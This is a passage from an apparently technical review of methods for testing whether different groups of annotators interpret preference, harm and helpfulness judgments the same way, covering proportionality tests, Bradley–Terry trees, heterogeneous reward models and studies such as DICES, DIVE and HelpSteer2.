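A group that answers at random will usually pass the proportionality test. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show this with a survey in which 318 people chose between plans to compensate for environmental damage. They compared 68 people who seemed to be choosing at random with the other 250. The test of equal raw coefficients gave a statistic of 209, far above its cut-off of about 11, but the proportionality test gave 8.34, just below its cut-off of 9.49. The groups passed the second test because the fitted model set the random group's consistency to about 0.00000002 times the other group's. This made all the random group's scores practically zero, and scores of zero are proportional to any other set of scores.

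Davis and colleagues also simulated a case that is harder to detect. One group cared about four features of the options, while the other cared about only two of them and chose less consistently. With 5,000 simulated people in each group, the statistic was 0.02 on 3 degrees of freedom, a nearly perfect pass. The fitted consistency ratio, 0.32, was also unremarkable. The less consistent group's coefficients were so small that the test couldn't distinguish zero weight on a feature from a scaled-down version of the other group's weight.

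Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the consistency ratio and rescaled scores for every group. The rescaled scores should include standard errors, because the risk of misreading the scores depends on the precision of the estimated ratio, not its size. It makes sense to check first that each group's choices differ from chance. The ratio should also be positive, since a group with exactly the opposite preferences would otherwise pass the test.

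### Failing without a difference in meaning

A failed test shows that no single ratio converts one group's scores into the other's. It doesn't show which responses caused the failure, whether the groups read the question differently or hold different values, or whether the difference matters for a particular use.

Ohdoko (2008), in *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test*, gives an example in which rejecting proportional preferences may not have mattered. People around Kobe and Yokohama chose between apartments that differed in price, air pollution and other features. The test firmly rejected proportional preferences, with a statistic of 117. But Ohdoko wanted to know only how much people would pay for cleaner air, and a separate test found no significant difference between the cities in that amount, though this doesn't prove that the amounts were equal. A developer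 who cares about one trade-off, such as accuracy against caution, should test it directly.

Random answers can also cause a failure if they come from only part of a group. Suppose half of a group scores X, Y and Z at 0, 1 and 4, and the other half picks at random. A Bradley–Terry model of the whole group gives scores of about 0, 0.36 and 1.20. Y's lead over X rises from 25% to 30% of Z's lead over X, because random answers shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With enough data, this group would fail the test against a group in which everyone holds the original scores.

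As with ratings, the test will reject too often if it treats each annotator's choices as independent. Resampling whole annotators rather than individual choices gives a more realistic estimate of how much the scores could vary by chance.

### Searching for the groups

The methods so far require the researcher to decide which groups to compare. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2011) presents Bradley–Terry trees, which search for groups using whatever is known about the annotators.

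The algorithm fits one model to everyone and calculates how far each person's choices pull each score up or down. To test age, it orders people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of these pulls. If preferences don't vary with age, the total fluctuates around zero. If older people like a response more than younger people do, the total moves away from zero and then returns, turning near the age at which preferences change. The algorithm repeats this test for every characteristic, corrects for the number of tests, and splits the sample on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of change. For a numeric characteristic such as age, it chooses the cut that most improves the fit. It repeats the whole process in each part until it finds no more significant changes or the groups get too small.

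In Strobl and colleagues' main example, 192 people saw photographs of the six finalists from a German television modelling contest, two at a time, and said which woman was more attractive. The algorithm first split the sample at age 52. It then split the younger people by whether they had watched the show regularly, and split those who hadn't by sex. Regular viewers in the younger group rated a finalist called Hana about twice as highly as the eventual winner, a much higher ratio than in any other group. Strobl and colleagues suggest that these viewers may have been responding to her personality. If so, the question measured something different for people who knew the women from television, although the choices alone can't confirm this.

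Bradley–Terry trees compare raw scores and have no separate term for consistency, so with enough data they would split group A from group B. In the modelling example, consistency can't explain all the differences between groups, because lower consistency pulls scores together but doesn't reverse their order. Women of 52 or under who hadn't followed the show placed Anni second and Anja fifth, while people over 52 placed Anja second and Anni last. A researcher could run the proportionality test on the groups that a tree finds, preferably with new annotators, since the algorithm picked those groups for being different.

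Comparing groups will not reveal a mistake that all of them share. Strobl and colleagues also analysed the preferences of 303 Viennese business students among six foreign universities. Stockholm was unpopular with every group the tree found, probably because most students wrongly believed that the teaching there was in Swedish.

The same software fits Rasch trees, which are used to find groups that show differential item functioning (DIF), according to its documentation, *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models*.

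### Adding the annotator's tastes

Louis Thurstone proposed a model of pairwise choice in 1927. In the form Sun and colleagues give, the probability of choosing i over j is Φ(s_i − s_j), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model gives much the same results as the Bradley–Terry formula once the scores are rescaled.

Thurstonian item-response models add a term for the person choosing. Psychologists use them for personality questionnaires in which people pick the statement that describes them best. In annotation, the appeal of response i to annotator n would be

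μ_i + b_i w_n + error

where w_n is the annotator's taste for some quality, such as warmth, and b_i is how much that taste affects the appeal of response i. The annotator chooses the response with more appeal at that moment.

Suppose the average appeal of X, Y and Z is 0, 0.6 + 0.5w and 1.2 − 0.5w, where w is an annotator's taste for warmth, and the error in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. An annotator with w = 0 then chooses Z over Y with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%, and one with w = 1.2 with probability Φ(−0.6), or 27%. For all three pairs, the probabilities from these two values of w are within a percentage point of those for groups A and C in the table. So the only difference between A and C could be how much they like warmth, with annotators of equal taste having the same choice probabilities in either group.

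If the aim is to measure annotators' tastes, A and C would then satisfy measurement invariance even though they fail the proportionality test. To check this, a researcher fits a model in which μ and b are equal in both groups but the average and spread of w can differ, and compares it with a model in which some of the μ and b values can also differ. If the first model fits much worse, some responses show DIF. The check requires several choices from each annotator, responses that both groups have judged, and an anchor, which it needs for the same reason as the tests on ratings do.

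### When each response appears only once

All these methods estimate a score for each response, which is impossible with most preference data. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model, ranking chatbots and training reward models. One public chatbot arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or about 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so two groups of annotators have no responses in common.

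The researcher has to describe responses by features that recur, such as length, accuracy and warmth. As Liu and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey, if a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Giving each group its own weights turns this into a test:

log-odds of choosing i over j in group g = β_g · (φ_i − φ_j)

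Here φ_i is the list of features of response i, and β_g is group g's list of weights. The proportionality test now checks whether one group's weights are a multiple of the other's. With K features and G groups, the test has (G − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, so five features and two groups give 4.

A developer could use a language model's internal representation of each response as the features, as reward models do. But a model with seven billion parameters may have 4,096 such features, so a test on two groups would involve 8,192 weights and 4,095 degrees of freedom. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable unless there are far more choices than weights, and even a trustworthy rejection wouldn't give the developer a plain description of what the groups disagree about. With so many features, it's better to check whether separate weights predict new annotators' choices better than shared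 weights with a consistency ratio do.

Errors in measuring the features carry over into the test. Suppose two groups care equally about accuracy and warmth, but the classifier that measures warmth works badly in group B's language, so half the variation in its ratings is noise. If the two features are unrelated, group B's weight on warmth will be estimated at roughly half its true value, while its weight on accuracy will be about right. The groups will seem to have different priorities. If both features were measured equally badly, group B would instead seem less consistent.

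Missing features are just as troublesome. Suppose both groups care only about accuracy, but the researcher has measured only length and warmth. If longer answers happened to be more accurate for group A's factual questions but not for group B's casual conversations, only group A will seem to like length. The groups may also pass the test despite a real difference, for example if they disagree about sarcasm and none of the features captures it.

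### Reward models that let consistency vary

Some recent reward models include a term for consistency. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) proposes a model in which the log-odds of a choice equal the annotator's "rationality" multiplied by the difference between two shared scores. Rationality depends on information about the annotator, such as age or gender. The scores are weighted sums of known features, and the fitting algorithm alternates between improving the feature weights and the rationality estimates. The method also produces confidence intervals for the scores, so a developer can pick the answer with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate.

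The model suits groups A and B, which share scores, but it wrongly assumes that A and C do too. If A and C supply equal numbers of choices and the features can represent any scores, the best fit gives X a score of 0 and Y and Z both 1.42, with equal rationality for the two groups. More data would narrow the confidence intervals around these scores but leave Y and Z tied, even though neither group scores them equally.

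If group A supplies nearly all the data, the fitted scores will be close to A's, and group C's estimated rationality will be about 0.43 times A's, even though C's annotators follow their own scores exactly as reliably as A's follow theirs. The fitting algorithm would also give C's choices less weight, because it multiplies each choice's influence on the scores by the annotator's rationality. An annotator with the opposite preferences to the majority would get a negative rationality, which the paper interprets as non-expert or even adversarial behavior.

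The idea of varying consistency comes from discrete-choice research. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* fitted models of this kind, some of which also let preferences vary from person to person, to ten datasets. Hess and Rose argue that a researcher can't separate variation in consistency from variation in preferences when both vary randomly between people, and that any improvement in fit comes from a more flexible distribution of preferences. They don't extend this objection to models that tie consistency to known characteristics, as the 2025 reward model does, but they warn that differences in preferences can still be mistaken for differences in consistency. Groups A and C are an example of this. A developer could guard against the mistake by running the proportionality test on the features before assuming shared scores.

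In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) assume the opposite, that each choice comes from one of several hidden subgroups, each with its own reward function, and that the mix of subgroups depends on the prompt. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry model then has an error that no amount of data can remove, and that the lower bound on this error rises with the variance of the subgroups' average choice probabilities.

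Those probabilities also differ when subgroups have the same scores but choose with different consistency. Groups A and B would therefore count as diverse under the theorem, and the method could assign them separate reward functions. To find out whether two subgroups disagree or differ only in consistency, a developer could score the same responses with both reward functions and check whether the gaps between responses are proportional.

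## Do ratings of harm mean the same thing across groups?

Groups of annotators differ in how much harm they report. Most of the evidence shows only that some groups give high harm ratings more readily than others. The evidence that the gap between groups depends on the topic is weaker, and hardly anyone has checked whether groups understand the question the same way.

### Differences in strictness

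The clearest example of a difference in strictness comes from individuals rather than groups. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) had four annotators with experience of disability rate the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5. The prompts covered twelve categories of harm to disabled people, such as dangerous advice and stereotyping. The annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but all four ranked the categories in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). Category averages can still hide disagreement about single prompts. Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator's highest-rated categories matched their own disability experience, which is hard to reconcile with near-identical rankings.

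Agreement was much lower when two annotators judged whether a chatbot's response was harmful. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, averaged 0.31. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and for erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. Kim and colleagues attribute this to real disagreement among disabled people, because the same guidelines produced agreement about physical harm. But guidelines can be clear about physical harm and vague about pity. Pity and erasure also have only about 30 responses each, and a difference in strictness alone would lower kappa. So the prompt ratings mainly show a difference in strictness, while the response labels could reflect differences in strictness, values or how annotators read the guidelines.

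For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't be due to the groups seeing different conversations.

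Annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The overall label is "unsafe" if the annotator answered yes to any of them. This rule magnifies small differences. An annotator with an independent 2% chance of answering yes to each question would label 28% of conversations unsafe, and one with a 3% chance would label 39% unsafe. It can also hide a difference in meaning, because two groups could have the same rate of unsafe labels even if one objects mostly to bias and the other to political opinions.

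In a later Rasch-style analysis of the 36,400 overall labels, Asian annotators called 39.1% of conversations unsafe, white annotators 28.7% and everyone else 33.9%. White annotators' log-odds of an "unsafe" label were 1.05 lower than Asian annotators' (standard error 0.47), so their odds could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 86% lower. There were only 21 Asian and 25 white annotators, so a few unusually strict or lenient people could account for much of the gap. If the gap is real, it shows a difference in strictness. The overall labels can't show whether the groups meant different things by "unsafe".

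### Does the gap depend on the topic?

The same analysis also let the racial gap vary by topic, which tests for differential rater functioning (DRF). It reports three notable terms, which are easy to misread. For example, the term for white annotators on health conversations is +0.68, which was interpreted as increased sensitivity to health content. But this term is added to the gap between white and Asian annotators on the model's baseline topic, gender and sexuality, which is −1.05. The gap on health is therefore −0.37, so white annotators were still more lenient than Asian annotators about health, but by less.

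Only one of the three terms, the one for the merged "other" group on miscellaneous conversations, has a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.013). With three racial groups and seven topics there are 12 such terms, so the chance of at least one p-value of 0.013 or lower would be about one in seven even if the gap were the same for every topic. The p-values are probably also too small, because the model accounts for differences in individuals' overall strictness but not in how they react to particular topics.

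The "other" group combines 23 Black, 22 Latino and 13 multiracial annotators. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino annotators agreed with one another more than other groups did, while multiracial annotators agreed less on two other measures, so an average over the merged group may not describe any of the three well.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used all 1,340 DICES conversations, including a larger set that Indian and American annotators had judged. It reports that the effect of each demographic trait depends on the others and on how harmful the conversation is. A gap between groups that changes with the level of harm resembles non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF), because a constant difference in strictness can't describe it.

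In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues looked at a wider range of traits. Annotators who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings. But traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

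Even the 6.9% of variance that the traits explained may be largely chance. Every annotator rated the same prompts, so traits can explain only the differences between the 100 annotators' average ratings. The larger model kept 24 predictors, and 24 random predictors would explain about 24% of the variation in those averages. If the averages account for a quarter of all the variance in ratings, random predictors would explain about 6% of the total, which is close to 6.9%. If the averages account for only a tenth, that figure falls to 2.4%, and the real traits would look more informative.

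Li and colleagues also found that some annotator traits changed how a prompt's content affected ratings. For example, harm to children raised ratings by different amounts depending on the annotator's race, sexual orientation and politics. This would be DRF, but the effects were small, and there were about 800 possible combinations of traits and prompt features.

*Who and What?* (2026) checked which effects on toxicity ratings held up across three splits of the data. Six interactions held up in at least two splits, all of them between two annotator characteristics and none between an annotator characteristic and a linguistic feature of the text. The only annotator characteristics that mattered in all three splits were opinions about the particular text, such as whether it should be removed. Those opinions are so close to a toxicity rating that they explain little about why people disagree.

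A gap that changes direction seems to be better evidence of DRF. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. The result for Black annotators is the reverse of what Sachdeva and colleagues found in the hate speech corpus.

A constant difference between insiders and outsiders can't explain this pattern, but differences in overall strictness could, because the insiders are different people each time. The same reversal would appear if Asian annotators were strict about everything, as the DICES figures hint, and the other three groups were lenient about everything. Comparing how each group rates content about the other groups would help test this explanation.

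In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested whether gaps between groups' ratings depend on the type of harm in AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, has ratings of 1,000 images by 637 people, recruited in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group would probably flag as unsafe and the others would pass.

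Women flagged more images than men did in all three categories: bias, violence and sexual content. This suggests that women were stricter in general. Black, Latino and South Asian annotators each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images that everyone else passed. These groups may be especially sensitive to bias, but general strictness could produce the same pattern. A group that is stricter by the same amount in every category will reach different verdicts only on images near the cut-off, so it will seem especially sensitive to bias if more of the bias images are near it. The researchers deliberately chose images that trained annotators had disagreed about, so these counts probably overstate how often verdicts would differ on ordinary images.

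### What cultural background adds

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that record both annotators' demographics and their countries, and found only eight. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, then fitted this model:

rating = average + culture + demographics + annotator + response + error

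Adding culture to a model that already included demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. Across all eight, it reduced the unexplained variance between annotators by an average of 4.6%. The reduction is a smaller share of the total variance in ratings, because differences between annotators are only part of that total.

One dataset, CulturalFrames, has a reduction of 18.5% and raises the average, which is about 2.7% without it. Each culture's annotators rated a different set of images in CulturalFrames, so stricter annotators can't be distinguished from worse images.

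The culture term adds the same amount to a group's rating of every response, so it can't show whether the group orders responses differently. Suppose one culture rates insults two points higher than another does and dangerous advice two points lower. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the culture effect is zero, even though the two cultures may mean different things by "harmful". If three-quarters of the responses are insults, the same rating differences produce a culture effect of one point, which looks like strictness. The model's interactions between culture and demographics don't help, because they don't include the response either.

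Saakyan and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity score for each response. They divided countries into four quadrants, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They then estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would call the response unsafe. The score is the probability that one quadrant would do so while the others would not, and a response counts as culturally sensitive if its score is above 0.5.

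Suppose three annotators from each of two quadrants judge a response. All three from the first call it unsafe, but only one from the second does. The estimated probabilities of an "unsafe" majority are 0.94 and 0.31. The score is 0.94 × (1 − 0.31), or about 0.64, so the response counts as culturally sensitive.

By this rule, 10.9% to 13.9% of responses were culturally sensitive in the four datasets with more than 100 usable responses. The overall rate of roughly 10% is a share of all the responses analysed, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of unsafe responses. With a cut-off of 0.7, the overall rate falls to about 3%.

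The sensitivity score is more informative than a culture effect because it identifies particular responses. In one dataset, none of the eight annotators from the secular, self-expression quadrant objected to a comment criticising the Catholic Church, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. A researcher can read such comments and judge what the groups disagree on.

But the score doesn't distinguish a difference in strictness from a difference in what the groups mean by harm. If one group is slightly stricter about everything, it will call some borderline responses unsafe that the other group calls safe. In the DICES set with Indian and American annotators, only the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant (presumably the Indian annotators) would have flagged 107 of the 130 sensitive responses, and only the other quadrant would have flagged the remaining 23. A difference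 in strictness would produce a lopsided split like this, though it wouldn't account for the 23.

Chance could explain those 23 and many of the other sensitive responses. Suppose every annotator in two quadrants has a 50% chance of calling a response unsafe, so the groups don't differ. The response would still count as culturally sensitive 22% of the time with three annotators from each quadrant, and about 30% of the time with 15 from each. This rate is much lower for responses that nearly everyone judges the same way, so the 10% figure depends partly on how many borderline responses a dataset contains. Shuffling the quadrant labels among annotators and recalculating the scores would show how many sensitive responses to expect by chance.

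A more direct test would add a term to the model for each combination of culture and response. If those terms varied more than expected by chance once the model accounted for overall strictness, the cultures would be ordering the responses differently.

### Do higher ratings track more harm in every group?

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing these ratings for invariance. They used the DIVE images, which trained annotators had also labelled as safe or unsafe under written guidelines. For each demographic group, they checked whether the trained annotators were more likely to have labelled an image unsafe if it had a higher harm rating.

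A group scores well on their first measure if this probability rises with each point on the scale, and on the second if it rates unsafe images higher than safe ones. Latino and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. They could distinguish safe from unsafe images, but a rating of 3 from them didn't reliably indicate a worse image than a rating of 2, at least by the guidelines.

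When Mishra and colleagues compared each group's ratings with those of everyone outside the group, instead of with the guidelines, the results changed, and Black groups did worst on both measures. They suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgments do. Which groups seem to deviate therefore depends on which reference the researcher trusts.

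A low score on the first measure also doesn't imply a different understanding of harm. Suppose the trained annotators call an image unsafe if its harm is at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A group that rates every image at its exact harm level gets the maximum score of 1. A group that adds one point to every rating, up to the limit of 4, gets only 0.67, although it sees the same harm in each image. The measure also works in the opposite direction from an invariance test, because it takes images with the same rating and compares how harmful they are.

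Mishra and colleagues applied the same measures to ratings that other researchers had collected for 107,620 comments. Toxicity ratings from groups for whom religion was important tracked the rest of the crowd's ratings less closely. These groups may count different things as toxic, but they also gave higher ratings on average, and greater strictness could lower their scores on these measures, as in the example.

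### Who are the "others"?

The most direct evidence about how people read a harm question also comes from the DIVE images. Annotators answered two questions on a scale from 0 to 4: "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, compared the averages:

| Annotators | Harm to you | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
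| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and white annotators falls from 0.39 points on the first question, about harm to themselves, to 0.19 on the second. The gap between women and men falls from 0.21 to 0.08. If Black annotators were stricter by a fixed amount, the gap between Black and white annotators would be the same on both questions. Many annotators chose 0 on the first question, but crowding at the bottom of the scale should shrink the gap on that question, which has the larger gap of the two.

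The two questions therefore work differently across groups. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since one asks for a personal reaction and the other for a prediction about other people. But the second doesn't specify which people, and Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators had different ideas of who the "others" were, from the general public to a particular community.

The five ethnic groups' ratings of harm to themselves average about 0.87, but every group's average estimate of harm to others is higher, from 1.04 to 1.24. If "others" meant people like the rest of the annotators, all five groups overestimated how harmful those people would find the images. More likely, many annotators had someone more sensitive in mind. Some of their comments suggest this, such as a comment that an image of Black men might offend Africans and another that "some people" could see red paint as violent.

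This is only indirect evidence that the groups read the question differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may instead have had the same people in mind but made different assumptions about how sensitive those people are. The comments can't show which explanation is right, because annotators left them on only 16.8% of the ratings and a third of annotators left none. A follow-up question asking whom the annotator had in mind would have been much more informative.

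Wang and colleagues did test one other explanation, that women rated harm to themselves higher because many of the images showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways. But when they removed all 350 sexual and gender-related images, the difference between men and women in how they answered the two questions hardly changed. Removing the images related to race or nationality also made little difference to the comparison between white and non-white annotators.

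However, a group's general strictness doesn't predict its verdict on every image. For one image whose prompt involved a racial slur, every non-Black annotator called the result unsafe and every Black annotator called it safe, although Black annotators gave higher harm ratings overall. Each image had only about 20 to 30 annotators, few of them Black, and the researchers picked this example because it was striking. But strictness can't explain such a reversal, and Black annotators may have understood the image differently or judged that this use of the word did no harm.

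### Judging something other than the response

Some annotators judged things the researchers hadn't asked them to judge. The instructions for the DIVE images told people to focus on the image, but some also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others treated poor image quality as harm. One annotator took a distorted face to be a sign of pain, while another dismissed the distortion in a different image as harmless.

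These are differences in what people thought they were rating. They violate measurement invariance between groups only if some interpretations are more common in some groups than in others. If more people in one group judge the prompt rather than the image, that group's harm ratings will be higher whenever an offensive prompt produces a harmless image, and the gap could easily be mistaken for a difference in values.

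Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to detect misunderstandings from the labels alone. Their method first marks which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. It then fits a simple model for each annotator that shows which concepts make an "unsafe" label more likely. They report using these models on DICES to find both misread instructions and demographic groups with different safety priorities.

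Comparing the weights helps find disagreements worth investigating, but the weights alone can't show what annotators meant. If one group gives more weight to mentions of drugs, it may think "unsafe" covers any illegal activity, or it may consider drugs more dangerous. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between unclear wording and different values is often blurry. The weights also depend on how consistently each annotator chooses, so they aren't directly comparable between annotators.

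Sometimes the question differs between groups by design. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety across cultures and languages, annotators in places such as South Korea, India and Singapore judged whether a response encouraged harm, illegal acts or danger within the local legal and social context. A response explaining how to buy a product that is legal in one country and banned in another could correctly be labeled "safe" in the first and "unsafe" in the second. Such labels make sense for a chatbot that adapts to each country, but a developer who pooled them to train a single reward model would be combining answers to different questions, even if every annotator had followed the instructions.

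## Do judgments of helpfulness mean the same thing across groups?

No published study appears to have applied the full sequence of invariance tests to helpfulness ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues call for such tests but do not run any. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from studies of which qualities predict annotators' choices. It shows differences between individuals more clearly than differences between groups.

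### Testing a composite

Helpfulness combines qualities such as correctness, detail, warmth and brevity. Psychometricians call this kind of construct formative, because any helpfulness a response has comes from these qualities. That makes it awkward for factor analysis, which assumes that the construct causes the answers. The qualities needn't be correlated, so a model with one construct could fit badly even if every group defined helpfulness in the same way.

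A researcher can instead regress the overall rating on a score for each quality and let the weights differ by group:

helpfulness = a_g + b_g × correctness + c_g × warmth + error

Suppose a user writes that their landlord has kept their deposit and that they are very upset. Two groups rate the helpfulness of four replies from 0 to 100, and each reply has scores out of 10 for correctness and warmth.

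| Reply | Correctness | Warmth | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and warm | 8 | 8 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct but cold | 8 | 2 | 78 | 60 |
| Wrong but warm | 2 | 8 | 42 | 60 |
| Wrong and cold | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 |

On average, group A rates the correct replies 48 points higher than the wrong ones, and the warm replies 12 points higher than the cold ones. Correct and wrong replies differ by 6 points in correctness, and warm and cold replies differ by 6 points in warmth, so group A's weights are 8 for correctness and 2 for warmth. Group B's weights are 5 for each. Both groups have an average rating of 60 and agree on the best and worst replies. A model with shared weights of 6.5 for correctness and 3.5 for warmth fits both groups' ratings of those two replies perfectly, but is off by 9 points on each group's ratings of the other two. With real data, the researcher would check whether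 separate weights reduce such errors by more than chance would.

The ratio of the weights matters more than their size, as in the proportionality test for pairwise choices, because a group that avoids the ends of the scale will have smaller weights on everything. Here the correctness weight is four times the warmth weight in group A and equal to it in group B.

The test works only if the responses differ in the relevant qualities. If the table had only its first and last replies, the groups would seem identical. Similarly, a group that cares about traditional values can't show it in a dataset where no reply expresses them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this is a serious problem in practice. When they drew four replies independently from one language model, as preference datasets usually do, only 15% of the sets included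 a reply that leaned toward traditional values, on average across models. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

The source of the quality scores matters too. The HelpSteer2 dataset contains ratings of each response's overall helpfulness from three to five annotators, on a scale of 1 to 5, and separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that a person's judgment of correctness agrees almost perfectly with their judgment of overall quality. Correctness may largely determine how helpful people find a response, but people may also rate a response as more correct because they like it. In that case, almost any group would seem to care about little except correctness. Scores from outsiders or software avoid this halo effect, though errors in those scores can distort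 the weights.

### Meaning or taste?

Groups can have different weights and still mean the same thing by "helpful". Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, while others prefer a secular one. If software scores the replies for religious content, the two groups' weights on that score will have opposite signs. But both groups may think a helpful reply comforts the user, and differ only in what they find comforting.

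Annotators could rate how comforting they find each reply. If both groups give comfort the same weight but disagree about which reply is comforting, they probably share a definition of helpfulness. If the groups still weight comfort differently, one may not count it as part of being helpful, or may just enjoy it less. Asking "how helpful is this?" and "how much do you like this?" separately would help distinguish these explanations.

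Annotators for most of the relevant datasets weren't asked about helpfulness. Those for Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues later collected, chose the response they preferred. PRISM's participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". People can answer such questions according to taste without misunderstanding them. HelpSteer2's annotators were asked about helpfulness, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the annotators' disagreements without comparing groups.

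### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, where four annotators compare each pair of responses. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. About 24% of roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 were divisive, as were 39% of roughly 10,000 in MultiPref. HelpSteer2 asked annotators a more specific question, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute its lower figure to that.

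They then developed a list of causes from 100 divisive pairs per dataset, and three of them independently classified 50 more from each. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages below overlap.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
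| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

If the percentages come from the 50 pairs, each could easily be off by more than ten points. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6 for both datasets). Still, style clearly accounts for much of the disagreement.

Some of these causes have little to do with the meaning of "helpful". For example, one user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described the server's good qualities in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who disagree about this pair may have different ideas of what the user wanted, even if they agree that a helpful response does what the user wants. A preference for length is harder to interpret, because an annotator who prefers the longer answer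 may think that being helpful means being thorough, or may just enjoy reading more text.

Buyl and colleagues studied what annotators do when principles conflict. They took 21 principles that a project had gathered from the public, and asked GPT-4o which of two responses better followed each one. When two principles favored different responses, they recorded which principle the annotator's choice agreed with. They counted these outcomes for each pair of principles, then used a formula like the Bradley–Terry model's to turn the counts into a priority score for each principle.

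Counts of how often annotators favor one quality over another would be useful for comparing groups if they were kept separate for each group rather than pooled. Suppose that when accuracy and reassurance conflict, group A chooses the more accurate response 80% of the time and group B does so 60% of the time. The groups might have the same priorities, with B choosing less consistently. If group B's figure were 40%, inconsistency alone couldn't explain the difference, because random choices pull the figure toward 50% but not past it. This comparison requires both groups to have judged the same conflicts, or at least similar ones.

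Buyl and colleagues also measured how often annotators made what they call arbitrary choices, meaning they chose a response that at least one principle opposed and none supported. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, 20.0% of the helpfulness labels and 14.0% of the safety labels were arbitrary in this sense. But "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the helpfulness figure. The list includes principles about avoiding harm, so an annotator asked only which response is more helpful may sincerely choose one that the principles oppose. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, less than 1% of its choices were arbitrary, presumably because they were compared with its own judgments.

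### How much do individuals and groups differ?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a survey that showed people in different countries the same replies. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four replies to each in their own language. Three replies were selected to represent the two ends and the middle of a range of values, such as secular to traditional. The fourth was a language model's default reply.

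In every country, people's average choices were spread widely around the middle of each range. If this spread reflects stable preferences, country is a poor guide to what an individual will prefer, but some of the spread is due to chance. The two ranges of values in the main analysis made up 70% of the prompts, so each person saw about seven prompts for each range if the two were equally common. If people chose at random among the three selected replies, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages would still be scattered around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Giving people the same prompts again would show how much of the spread reflects stable preferences.

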